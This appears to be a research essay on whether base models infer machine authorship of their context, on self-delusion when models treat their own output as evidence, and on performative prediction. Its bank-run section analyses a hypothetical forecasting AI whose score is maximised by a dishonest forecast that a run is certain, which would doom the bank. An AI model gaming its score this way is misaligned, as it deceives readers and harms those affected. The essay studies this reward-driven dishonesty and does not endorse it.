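Base models have access to the information needed to tell model-written text from human text, but there is little good evidence that they use it to infer who wrote their context. The best-known reports of such inference come from people who chose which outputs to keep. In the closest controlled test, base models' answers about authorship were mostly near chance.

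### Inferring a hidden author

A predictor can't observe who wrote a document, but it can update on every token. In terms of log-odds, Bayes' rule is a running sum:

log-odds after n tokens = prior log-odds + Σ ln [P(token | language model) / P(token | human)],

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens.

Suppose, for illustration, that language models wrote 1% of all documents, and that each token of such a document adds an average of 0.05 nats of evidence that a model wrote it. The prior odds are 1 to 99, a log-odds of −4.6, so the odds become even after about 92 tokens. After 184 tokens, the probability that a model wrote the document is 99%. If the share were 24%, as Visokay and colleagues estimated for web pages, the odds would be even after 23 tokens. A 40-token chat message supplies only 2 nats, which would raise the probability from 1% to 7%, so a reader should still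 think a person probably wrote it.

This inference needn't appear in words. If π is the current probability that a language model is the author, the best prediction is

P(next) = π · P(next | language model) + (1 − π) · P(next | human).

A rise in π would therefore change the model's ordinary predictions, even if the text never mentions AI.

When the predictor has generated the context itself, π depends on how good its samples are. Samples from a perfect predictor have the same statistics as the training data, so π stays at 1% on average. In about one run in a hundred, the predictor would generate the kind of document that language models write, and π would rise towards 1 as the document grew. π rises on average only if the samples differ from the training data in ways the predictor can detect.

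*Conditioning Predictive Models* compares how hard it is to generate realistic text with how hard it is to tell generated text from real text. Hubinger and colleagues expect telling them apart to be easier, because some things are easier to check than to produce. For example, a model that can't factor a number could still multiply two proposed factors and see that they are wrong. They accept that the opposite holds for some problems. The sampling temperature matters too. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which human writers don't do. The GPT-3 base model davinci produced a lot of repetition and memorised text at that setting.

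### Loops and broken stories

*Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a blog post about a pseudonymous AI researcher's experiments, reports that GPT-3 sometimes got stuck repeating a sentence and then wrote "This is an example of text produced by a transformer language model". The post's explanation is that GPT-3's training data included discussions of its predecessor GPT-2, and that many of the endless loops in that data were examples of GPT-2's output. People seldom write the same line six times in a row, so a loop could easily supply 4.6 nats of evidence within a few tokens that a language model wrote the text.

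The example in the post is less convincing than this explanation. GPT-3 was writing documentation for Loom, Janus's tool for writing with language models, and the text had just introduced some continuations by "the computer". After several lines containing only the word "and", GPT-3 wrote a sentence announcing an essay on how to use GPT-2. The text was already about AI, so a human author might have mentioned GPT-2 there too. The sentence also presents GPT-2 as the essay's topic rather than its author.

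Janus also found that characters in GPT-3's stories sometimes began to suspect that their world wasn't real. This happened most often after a mistake, such as a mobile phone in a Victorian setting. If a person had written the story, the phone would probably be a sign of a dream or a simulation, so GPT-3 continued with characters who discussed that possibility. On this explanation, the model treated the mistake as part of a human author's strange plot. Talk of simulated worlds is therefore poor evidence that GPT-3 inferred that a machine wrote the text.

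### What happens when people choose the branches

Loom shows several continuations of a text, and the user picks one to extend or goes back to an earlier point. The blog post quotes a Harry Potter pastiche in which the characters come close to describing GPT-3, and calls it a "rigged demo". Janus spent a long time generating branches and chose a favourite, and the blogger then quoted the best parts.

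People with research access to the GPT-4 base model similarly reported that text they generated in Loom tended to start describing itself and Loom, and did so sooner than with earlier models. Sometimes the model produced text scolding the user for letting it write gibberish, then ended the document. One of these users, who typically generated four continuations at a time, acknowledged that selecting for interesting and consistent text often favored self-description. When the same user steered one session towards a different subject, only indirect allusions appeared.

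Even mild selection among continuations can have a large effect. Suppose a story has to take four plot turns before its narrator turns out to be a language model, and any single continuation has a 32% chance of taking the next turn. Without selection, all four turns happen 0.32⁴ ≈ 1% of the time. A user who sees four continuations at each step, and picks one that takes the next turn whenever there is one, gets each turn with probability 1 − 0.68⁴ ≈ 79% and all four 38% of the time. The user doesn't have to be looking for this ending, as long as each turn makes the story more interesting.

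The person choosing which branches to keep knows that a language model is writing, and those choices also leave traces in the text that affect later predictions. So these reports show that base models can produce such statements, but not how often they would do so unaided. The scolding is somewhat better evidence than the self-description, because users were presumably not trying to get it. To show that the model was responding to authorship, researchers would need to count how often such statements appear in unselected continuations of both human-written and model-written text.

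### Truesight

Users of base models call the ability to infer hidden facts about an author "truesight". One user pasted a new comment by a well-known pseudonymous essayist into the GPT-4 base model, added a date and the word "Author:", and got the essayist's name. The comment was new, so the model can't have memorised its byline. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B named a blogger in the same way, but its output included extra letters, which may have come from an old subscription form on the blog.

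Other successes were partial. The GPT-4 base model continued one user's personal essay with a second post that listed several unusual beliefs. The user held some of these beliefs and didn't think the essay had hinted at them, but the list also included beliefs the user didn't hold and omitted their main interest, AI. Another user found that the model tended to overestimate how typical authors were of their social circles, and that this error mostly disappeared when the model had more good text to work from.

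If a base model can identify one blogger among thousands, it could plausibly recognise the style of a popular chatbot, which has probably written far more of the web than the blogger has. However, people are more likely to share correct identifications than failed ones, and a base model can also mistake a human for a language model. In a dialogue about an unpublished essay, the GPT-4 base model eventually generated text accusing the essay's human author of smelling like GPT-2.

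### The byline test

The text-davinci-002 example, in which the model attributed its own article to "an AI writer", involved less selection, since Hubinger and colleagues report that all their samples were first attempts. The model named "Sophia" when the byline came before the article, so the two answers look like estimates of authorship made before and after reading it.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that most of the model's probability was on an AI author by the end of the article. But they sampled at temperature zero, which shows only the most likely token at each step. That token could have had a probability of 20% if the rest was spread over many human names. The article was also about AI, so the topic alone may have made an AI author more likely. A more informative experiment would report the probabilities and add a human-written article of the same length and subject, with the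 byline in the same place. The model they tested, text-davinci-002, also wasn't a pure base model.

### Base models that call themselves ChatGPT

In 2024, *Me, Myself, and AI* introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tested base models more systematically. Its more than 13,000 questions fall into seven categories and cover abilities such as recognising the model's own text, predicting its own behaviour and following instructions that depend on knowing what it is. All 16 models scored above chance overall. Chat models did better than their base models on this dataset but not on tests of general knowledge, so post-training seems to have improved abilities specific to these tasks.

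In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans, one of the researchers, discussed a more open-ended task. The researchers asked models to describe themselves and their situation in detail, but the questions didn't mention AI. Evans had expected the GPT-4 base model to answer as a person would, with a name, a job and a city. It sometimes did, but 15 of its 20 answers discussed AI. In some, the speaker directly identified itself as a neural network. Others drifted into code for language models, and many were incoherent. Evans's best guess is that the model predicted an AI's reply because the questions resembled those people ask AI systems, and that it had no deeper knowledge of what it was.

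That would still be an inference about a hidden speaker, but it concerns who will answer the questions. People wrote the questions, so the result doesn't show whether the model could tell when a language model had written its context.

Newer base models often name a particular assistant when asked about their identity. In the LessWrong post *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers put each of 22 identity questions to the base version of OLMo-3 32B eight times. It identified as GPT in 25.6% of answers, as Claude in 4.0%, as DeepSeek in 4.0% and as Gemini in 2.3%. Of the nine base models tested, all named GPT most often except Pythia, whose training data predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. ChatGPT appears 62.8 million times in OLMo-3's pretraining data and DeepSeek 65,831 times, so the answers seem to follow what people write about most.

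The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo-3 on 1,000 answers to everyday questions, after removing items that mentioned AI models or companies:

| Source of the answers | Identified as GPT | Identified as Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| People | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 52.8% |

The rise from 2.8% to 52.8% is good evidence that the base model already associated a style of writing with the name Claude. When the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in caveman-style broken English and fine-tuned three post-trained models on them, most of the effect disappeared in two of the three. Base models with more recent training data showed larger effects, perhaps because that data contained more text by language models.

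Training OLMo-3 on human answers raised the rate at which it claimed to be GPT by 20 points. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model infers from style whether a person or a machine is speaking, because human prose should then have made it call itself an AI less often. The prompts labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant", which may have been enough to suggest an AI. Style then affected which AI it named. The study used one training run per condition. Fine-tuning also changes the model itself, so the result doesn't show that a base model would draw the same conclusion from a passage in its context.

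Other work suggests that much of the habit of speaking as an AI comes from post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) steered the base models of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with an activation direction associated with the Assistant, taken from their post-trained versions. The base models mostly described themselves as helpful kinds of people, which suggests that the direction became linked to AI after pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) followed small Pythia and OLMo 2 models through pretraining, and OLMo 2 through post-training as well. It found that supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues made first-person AI language the default. Even after post-training, the model's descriptions of itself depended heavily on the framing of the request and on the chat template. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

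### Controlled tests

Most of the null results for base models that seem to conflict with this evidence come from testing whether a model recognizes its own text, not whether it infers that a language model wrote it. G. and Lindsey found that base models were no more confident on their own text than on other models' text, but language models wrote every reply in that comparison, so a base model could have classed them all as machine-written and shown no gap. A small Llama base model scored at chance when distinguishing its own text from human text, but it had to say whether it was the author.

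A base model's token probabilities provide evidence of whether a language model wrote a text. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector from the token probabilities of a single pretrained model. The detector measures how much more probable each token is given the full preceding text than given only the last few tokens, then subtracts the increase that the model itself would expect. Averaged over the benchmarks, a randomly chosen AI text scored higher than a randomly chosen human text about 95% of the time.

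An outside program computes this score, so the result doesn't show that the model uses it. Inferring authorship from the score also depends on the prior probability that a language model wrote the text. The detector caught 79.6% of AI texts at a false alarm rate of 5%. If language models wrote 1% of documents, only 14% of flagged documents would be AI-written, compared with 83% if they wrote 24%.

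*Represented but misread* comes closest to testing the inference itself. It asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether a human or an AI had written various German texts, and compared the probabilities they gave to the two answers. The table converts the results into the chance that a model rated a random AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a random human text, so 50% is guessing:

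| Base model | Chat messages | Newspaper articles | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 44% | 63% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 49% | 88% |
| Qwen3 8B | 32% | 40% | 65% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48% | 46% | 47% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 44% | 52% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49% | 66% | 50% |
| Probes on activations (median) | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

Gemma 3 12B did well on the textbook summaries, so at least one base model can sometimes answer the question. But all six scored below 50% on the chat messages. These had only 25 words each, which might explain a score near 50% but not Qwen3's 32%. Qwen3 tended to treat long words and nouns as signs of AI writing, but in these messages they were more common in the human writing.

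The probes did much better, but classifiers that only counted words did at least as well, so this doesn't show that the models had worked out who the author was. The probes also didn't find a general feature for AI authorship. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on the newspaper articles ranked the chat messages in the wrong order. One might expect a model that had inferred "a language model wrote this" to represent that conclusion similarly for both kinds of text.

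Base models also made too little use of the prior. When the share of AI texts stated in the prompt rose from 20% to 80%, their log-odds that a text was AI-written should have risen by ln 16, or 2.77 nats, but rose by only 0.18 to 1.40 nats. Some of the failure may come from not knowing which features go with which answer in a given set of texts, since 16 labelled examples raised Gemma 3 4B's score on the chat messages from 44% to about 63%. Like the tests of self-recognition, this test relied on a base model's answers to a question.

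### An experiment that would decide it

A better test would measure the base model's predictions without asking it about authorship. Researchers could take texts that people wrote after the model's training data ended, and pair each text with a version that has the same opening but is continued by a language model. They would match the two continuations for topic, length, quality and average surprise, then add the same neutral passage to both, ending where people and language models usually choose different words. If the base model had inferred which kind of author wrote the continuation, its prediction should shift towards the word that kind of author usually chooses.

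Copying the style of the preceding text could produce the same shift, so the researchers would also vary the date at the top of the page. A page from 2012 can't contain an essay by a modern chatbot. If the shift were much smaller with the early date, the model would be combining the style with what it knows about the world, as the worked example requires. If the date made no difference, copying the style would be the simpler explanation. The shift should also grow with the length of the passage, and it should be weak or absent in a model such as Pythia, whose training data contains very little text by chatbots.

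## What goes wrong when a model treats its own output as evidence?

A model reading its own output can make two opposite errors. In the first, called self-delusion, it treats its guess as if an informed writer had written it, and becomes certain of something it made up. In the second, it recognises the guess as its own and predicts whatever it would say next, so any continuation counts as correct and the text need not match the facts. The theory behind self-delusion is solid, and experiments show that language models build on mistakes in their context, though researchers planted most of those mistakes.

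### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains self-delusion with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

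In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. The model learns both facts and predicts the expert's games as well as anyone could without knowing where the prize is.

Now the model plays the game itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it samples a box from its own predictions and gets, say, box 1. It then has to predict what is inside. If it treats the choice like one of the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

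P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize. It would have done the same if it had sampled box 2. The correct probability is ½, because a random choice provides no evidence about where the prize is.

The error comes from confusing conditioning with intervening. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with a farm where the season affects both the rain and how long a sprinkler runs. Conditioning is like seeing the sprinkler running, which tells an observer something about the season, and so about the rain. Intervening, written do(sprinkler on), is like turning the sprinkler on, which gives no information about either because it cuts the link between the action and its usual causes. The intervention still leaves the action's effects in place.

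In the box game, the prize's location is a hidden common cause, or confounder. It determines which box the expert opens and also what is inside. When the model picks a box without knowing the location, its choice is an intervention, so the two locations stay equally likely:

P(prize | do(choose box 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

A single choice rarely produces complete certainty, but weaker evidence can add up. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice between five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If a model treats its own choice of a machine as the expert's, the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any one of the others, rise sixfold. A payout then multiplies the odds by 3, and a failure divides them by 3:

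| Result of choosing a machine | Change in odds if the choice counts as evidence | Correct change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | × 18 | × 3 |
| No payout | × 2 | ÷ 3 |

The deluded model therefore grows more confident in a machine even when the machine fails to pay. In one of three simulated runs, it chose the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. It settled on a wrong machine in another run and on the best one in the third. When the choices counted as interventions, the model tried more machines early on and mostly chose the best one by the end of each run.

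### When the error disappears

In text, the hidden common cause is what the writers knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical language model answering questions about a research paper. The model is unsure who wrote the paper and samples the name "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author have usually seen the paper, so a name in the training data is good evidence of who wrote it. The model treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence and goes on to write confidently about Maxwell's paper.

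The error disappears if the model's context includes what the expert saw. With the paper's title page in the context, the name the model sampled adds no information. Very informative observations nearly eliminate the error too, so Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to matter little in many domains. It should be worst when the context contains little information about the hidden facts and the model has no way to look them up.

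There is also no error if the text itself determines the facts. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the choice of box came first and determined where the prize went, the model would be right to infer the location from its choice. Similarly, in fiction, once a model has written that the butler has a limp, this is true in the story, and later sentences should be consistent with it. In the game of twenty questions that Shanahan and colleagues describe, no object exists until the answers have narrowed it down. A language model therefore has to distinguish claims that become true when it writes them from claims about a world that was already there, rather than ignore everything it has written.

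The model would also have to distinguish its own tokens from outside ones. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating the same token as two different symbols, depending on whether it came from the model or from outside. They compare this to the copy of each movement command that the brain is thought to send to its sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. Chat formats roughly mark this distinction by labeling the Assistant's turns, but a prefill puts someone else's words under that label.

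### Training on the model's own output

More records of the expert don't help, because the model already predicts them perfectly. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching instead. At each step, the model predicts the expert's action and then samples its own action, which goes into the history. The expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and the model's log loss depends on the probability it gave to that answer. The expert's answer doesn't stay in the history, and the game continues from the model's own action.

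Suppose the box game has a second round with the prize in the same place, and nobody looks inside the box after the first. The model picks box 1 at random. In half of these games the expert then says "box 1" and in the other half "box 2", so the model's loss is lowest if it gives each a probability of ½. It learns that its own earlier choice was uninformative. In general, the model learns to predict

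P(expert's next action | do(model's past actions), observations).

This requires an expert who can respond to the model's mistakes. If a recorded expert opened box 2 and the model samples box 1, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Even unlimited recordings wouldn't solve this, because any that start with box 1 come from games in which the prize was in box 1.

When a model's false belief is about an outcome, feedback from the environment may be enough to correct it. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten bits of the code were always the same and five changed from game to game. The experts knew the whole code, so the model learned that the lock opens after someone has set the last five switches, and it expected the same of its own attempts. The researchers then retrained it on its own games, labelled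 as failures if it hadn't found the code. This removed most of the false confidence, and their measure of delusion, which is zero when there is none, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's accuracy barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. This is what we would expect, because retraining can't reveal five random bits.

The same paper describes a related error about the model's future moves. In a game of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among random players who win, two thirds started with a heart, because most players who start with a diamond choose a heart later and lose. A model trained on random players and asked for winning play therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always choose diamonds after starting with one. It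 makes this error because it chooses its first move as if a random player would make the later ones. Each time the model is retrained on its own wins, the odds of starting with a diamond double, from 1 to 2 to 1 to 1, then 2 to 1, and so on.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may help language models partly by removing such errors. Their experiments used only small models and simple games.

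### Do language models build on their own mistakes?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the easy job of keeping a running total. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a list in the prompt and added that number to the total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured how often the model added correctly on turn 100. With an error-free history, models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy fell, and larger models were no less susceptible than smaller ones.

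The prompt contains everything needed to do the sum, so this differs slightly from the padlock error. The hidden cause is more likely to be the writer's reliability. A transcript full of wrong totals probably comes from someone who is bad at adding, so a good predictor of transcripts predicts another wrong total. A student who has made five mistakes might also expect a sixth, but wouldn't write down a wrong answer to match that forecast. A language model that samples from its predictions does something close to writing down the mistake it forecasts.

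Several studies have tested whether it matters that a mistake appears as the model's own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's reply. For instance, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28% in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models had the ability to correct it. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the gap by 76%.

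In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) moved a wrong claim out of the model's reasoning and into a message from the user, a tool or a memory system, without changing a character of the claim. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the most effective of these sources significantly raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 problems. The versions with a new source also repeated the claim, while the baseline showed it once. Using a control experiment, the researchers attributed part of the gain to setting the claim apart from the surrounding text.

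If a model's own output deserves no weight as evidence and a user's statement deserves some, models should challenge their own claims more readily than a user's. These models challenged users' claims more readily. But a model can fail to reject a claim without believing it. Chen and colleagues found that models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong one. Tsui attributes this gap to ordinary fine-tuning data, in which assistants almost never correct themselves. A model may let "1 + 1 = 3" stand simply because assistants in its training data usually stop after giving an answer.

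Other results suggest that authorship matters less than repetition. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrong answers to spatial reasoning problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the assistant's and by 39% when the user suggested it. On coding problems, the drops were 36% and 45%. The assistant's label had the larger effect only on controversial opinions. Models reversed their usual stance in 28% of responses after seeing the opposite stance in their own earlier turn, and in 18% after seeing it from the user.

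Repetition also made models more confident. Nam and colleagues measured the entropy of Gemma 2 9B's answers over 50 attempts on a set of hard science questions. The entropy fell from 0.86 bits to zero after ten earlier assistant turns had given the same wrong option. The researchers had picked that option at random, so the model needn't have found it plausible. Entropy also fell when the repeated answers were correct.

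It is less clear how much a model benefits from reasoning before it answers. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with thinking enabled were unaffected by earlier errors, even when the entire history was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text. Alternatively, the models may have started afresh each time because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 recovered from planted errors much better than other models.

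Reasoning models do worse on a problem when they first have to check a wrong attempt at it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models incorrect draft solutions, mostly written by other models, and told them to check each draft first. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%. On one set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% with one wrong draft, while GPT-5 only fell from 89% to 88%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. On an arithmetic puzzle, their new solutions still resembled the wrong draft in structure.

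Most of these mistakes came from researchers or other models, so these studies test how a model responds to wrong text, sometimes labeled as its own. Two results concern a model's real output. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, its accuracy gradually declined, while a majority vote over independent attempts improved it. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have been unable to correct the rest. Mistaken trust in text labeled as their own could therefore explain a much smaller share of natural errors than of planted ones.

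### When a model predicts itself

Hubinger and colleagues raise the opposite problem, in which a model infers that it is the author. If it continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", it has accurately predicted its own output, even though the answer is wrong. A model could infer that it is the author from information about how its software works, or because that is the most likely explanation of the text.

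A simple equation shows when the prediction loses its anchor. Let d be the distribution of what another author would write next, s the model's forecast of its own next words, and π the probability it gives to being the author. Its prediction is then

p = (1 − π)d + πs.

If the model forecasts its own words perfectly, then s = p, and the equation gives p = d for any π below 1. At π = 1 it becomes p = p, which every prediction satisfies. So in principle, even slight doubt about authorship makes the model predict what another author would write. But a network's forecast of its own output is probably imperfect, and any error in s is multiplied by π in the prediction. The prediction includes half of that error at π = 0.5 and almost all of it at π = 0.99. Hubinger and colleagues expect models to be better at recognising generated text than at producing realistic text, which would make a model more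 likely to be nearly certain that it wrote the text.

A related problem can arise when a model infers that its input is a prompt. Suppose the input is an article, dated decades ahead, that announces a complete solution to a famous problem. The model may assign a higher probability to someone trying to get a prediction out of a language model than to the article being real, especially if its training data contains many prompts. The most likely continuation of a prompt is often more prompt, so the model might write further instructions instead of continuing the article. Even a model that only predicts internet text could do this if it infers that the page comes from a collection of prompts.

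Hubinger and colleagues consider two kinds of remedy for both problems. One is to keep the model from finding out that an input is artificial. Developers could have a second model reject inputs that look artificial, or attach dates and web addresses to all text and make sure they are always genuine in training. The researchers doubt this would work, because the second model would have to be at least as good at spotting fakes as the first, and leaving out the details that are hardest to fake could itself reveal that the input is artificial.

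The other remedy, which they prefer, is for the model to continue the text as if it had appeared on the internet. Whether training produces this behaviour depends on which rule a network learns when several rules fit the training data equally well. They also expect developers to work on these problems for commercial reasons, because a model that only writes longer prompts or produces arbitrary text is useless. Today's assistants usually answer a prompt instead of extending it, so post-training seems to have largely dealt with the problem of longer prompts.

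### What should a predictor do with its own words?

Self-delusion happens when a model doesn't take into account that it wrote the text it is treating as evidence. A model that predicts itself avoids this mistake, but it then has nothing outside itself to predict. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models do seem to register their own text, at least implicitly. That could help them avoid self-delusion, but it also makes possible the opposite error of predicting only themselves.

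Continuing the text as if it had appeared on the internet protects against only one of these errors. On the internet, a page that names Maxwell as a paper's author is good evidence that Maxwell wrote it. A model that treats its own guess as such a page stays anchored to internet text, but it becomes certain that Maxwell is the author. The remedy therefore works for a prompt that someone chose as a hypothetical situation, but not for facts that the model made up along the way.

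The target of counterfactual teaching avoids both errors. The predictor should estimate what an informed outside author would write next, given everything the predictor has observed and that its own words are now on the page. The outside author gives the predictor an external reference point, and treating its own words as interventions keeps it from counting them as evidence about the world.

In the Maxwell example, suppose the model gave that name a 20% probability before sampling. The probability should stay at 20% whether the model samples "Maxwell" or another name. If it samples "Maxwell", its next sentence should say that the attribution is uncertain, or correct it if another name is more likely. If a user who has seen the title page then says "Maxwell", the probability should rise sharply. One could test a model by comparing its confidence in these cases.

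The rule needs a qualification for reasoning. The intermediate results a model writes during a long multiplication contain no information that wasn't already in the question and the network. A predictor with unlimited computing power could therefore ignore them, but a real network can't do the whole calculation in one forward pass, so it should rely on a written result to the extent that the method that produced it is reliable. It should be able to trust a carefully calculated product while giving no weight to a name it picked at random, even if both appear in the same reply under the same label.

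## What is the best prediction when the prediction changes the outcome?

When a prediction changes the outcome, the prediction that comes true usually isn't the one that scores best, and neither is necessarily good for the people it affects. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

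The usual theory of scoring doesn't cover predictions that change the outcome, because a proper scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy only if the forecast can't affect the event. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, and according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most later work makes it too.

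### Forecasts that come true

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p for some event. Let f(p) be the event's probability once people have seen the forecast. If nobody reacts, f(p) is the same for every p. If f(p) = p, the forecast is a fixed point, meaning it is still accurate after publication. In the extreme case of a language model predicting its own next word, every forecast is a fixed point.

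For an event that either happens or doesn't, f always has a fixed point if it is continuous. Since f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line where f(p) = p and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this to any finite number of outcomes.

There is only one fixed point if any change in the forecast changes the outcome's probability by at most L times as much, for some constant L below 1. If there were two fixed points 20 percentage points apart, moving the forecast from one to the other would change the outcome's probability by the full 20 points, but this condition allows a change of at most 20 × L points, which is less than 20.

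If f jumps, there may be no fixed point. Suppose drivers take a certain road, and jam it, whenever the forecast chance of a jam is below 50%, and avoid it otherwise. In an example with the same structure from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecaster who keeps correcting the last forecast alternates between 0% and 100% forever. If the penalty is the squared error, the best forecast is 50%, even though the road is then always clear.

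### Stable predictions and best-scoring predictions

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for a model with parameters θ. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using the model, and let ℓ be the loss.

- A performatively optimal model minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z from D(θ). Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data.
- A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss on the data that its own use produces, with those data held fixed.

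*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable if it is optimal on the data it induces, so retraining it on those data would return the same model. For probability forecasts, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points. This holds for any strictly proper score, meaning one for which honest reporting is the only optimal policy when the forecast doesn't influence the outcome.

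A version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, with invented values, shows how the two standards differ. An event has a 70% chance if the forecast is 50%, and each further 10 points in the forecast add 2 points to the chance. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting chance, is 75%, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. But a forecast of 83.3% raises the chance to 76.7% and has a lower expected squared error, 0.1833, because making the event easier to predict reduces the error by more than the forecast's inaccuracy adds.

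In general, let μ be the distance of the event's probability from 50% when the forecast is neutral, and let ε be how strongly that probability responds to the forecast. The stable forecast is then μ/(1 − ε) away from 50%, and the best-scoring forecast is μ/(1 − 2ε) away. The two are equal only if ε is zero.

### The bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run after a forecast p is

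f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. Suppose the AI receives a quadratic score, which is twice the probability it gave to what actually happened, minus p² + (1 − p)². An accurate forecast then has an expected score of p² + (1 − p)². The table compares the three honest forecasts with three others:

| Forecast chance of a run | Actual chance after the forecast | Expected score |
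|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Announcing that a run is certain gets the highest score. That forecast is dishonest, since the forecaster knows the chance will be 94.6%, and it is also the worst of the six for the bank. An honest forecast of 10% would probably have saved the bank.

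The quadratic score gives no weight to the bank's survival. Among the honest forecasts, 10% and 90% tie because the outcome is equally predictable at either probability. Exaggeration breaks the tie because exaggerating upward pushes the outcome closer to certainty than exaggerating downward does. Announcing 100% brings the chance of a run within 5.4 points of certainty, while announcing 0% leaves it at 8.1%. If the middle fixed point were at 40% instead of 60%, the table would be mirrored and a forecast of 0% would score best.

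The log score, which is the negative of log loss, penalizes false certainty much more. A forecast of 100% would get a score of minus infinity if the run didn't happen. The best forecast under the log score is about 97.3%, and the run then has a 93.7% chance of happening. In this example, switching to the log score makes the forecast more accurate, but the bank still probably fails.

### Repeated retraining

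Suppose instead that the newspaper doesn't plan for its own influence. It covers many similar banks, publishes a forecast, observes how often runs follow, and uses that frequency as its next forecast. Each round then replaces the forecast p with the observed frequency f(p).

Starting from 50%, the forecasts fall to 47.6%, 44.6%, 41.0% and so on, reaching 10.7% after 11 rounds. Starting from 70%, they rise to 71.8%, then 73.8%, and eventually approach 90%. The forecasts approach 10% from any starting point below 60% and 90% from any starting point above it.

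This happens because each round multiplies the distance from a nearby fixed point by roughly the slope of f there, which is 0.4 at 10%, 0.64 at 90% and 1.225 at 60%. Small errors therefore shrink around the two outer fixed points and grow around the middle one. A forecast of exactly 60% would persist, but any disturbance would make it drift towards 10% or 90%.

Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. For one probability and a squared error, the last condition is that the slope of f stays between -1 and 1. They also construct cases where the failure of a single condition keeps retraining from converging. When all the conditions hold and the data respond only weakly to the model, the stable model is close to the optimal one.

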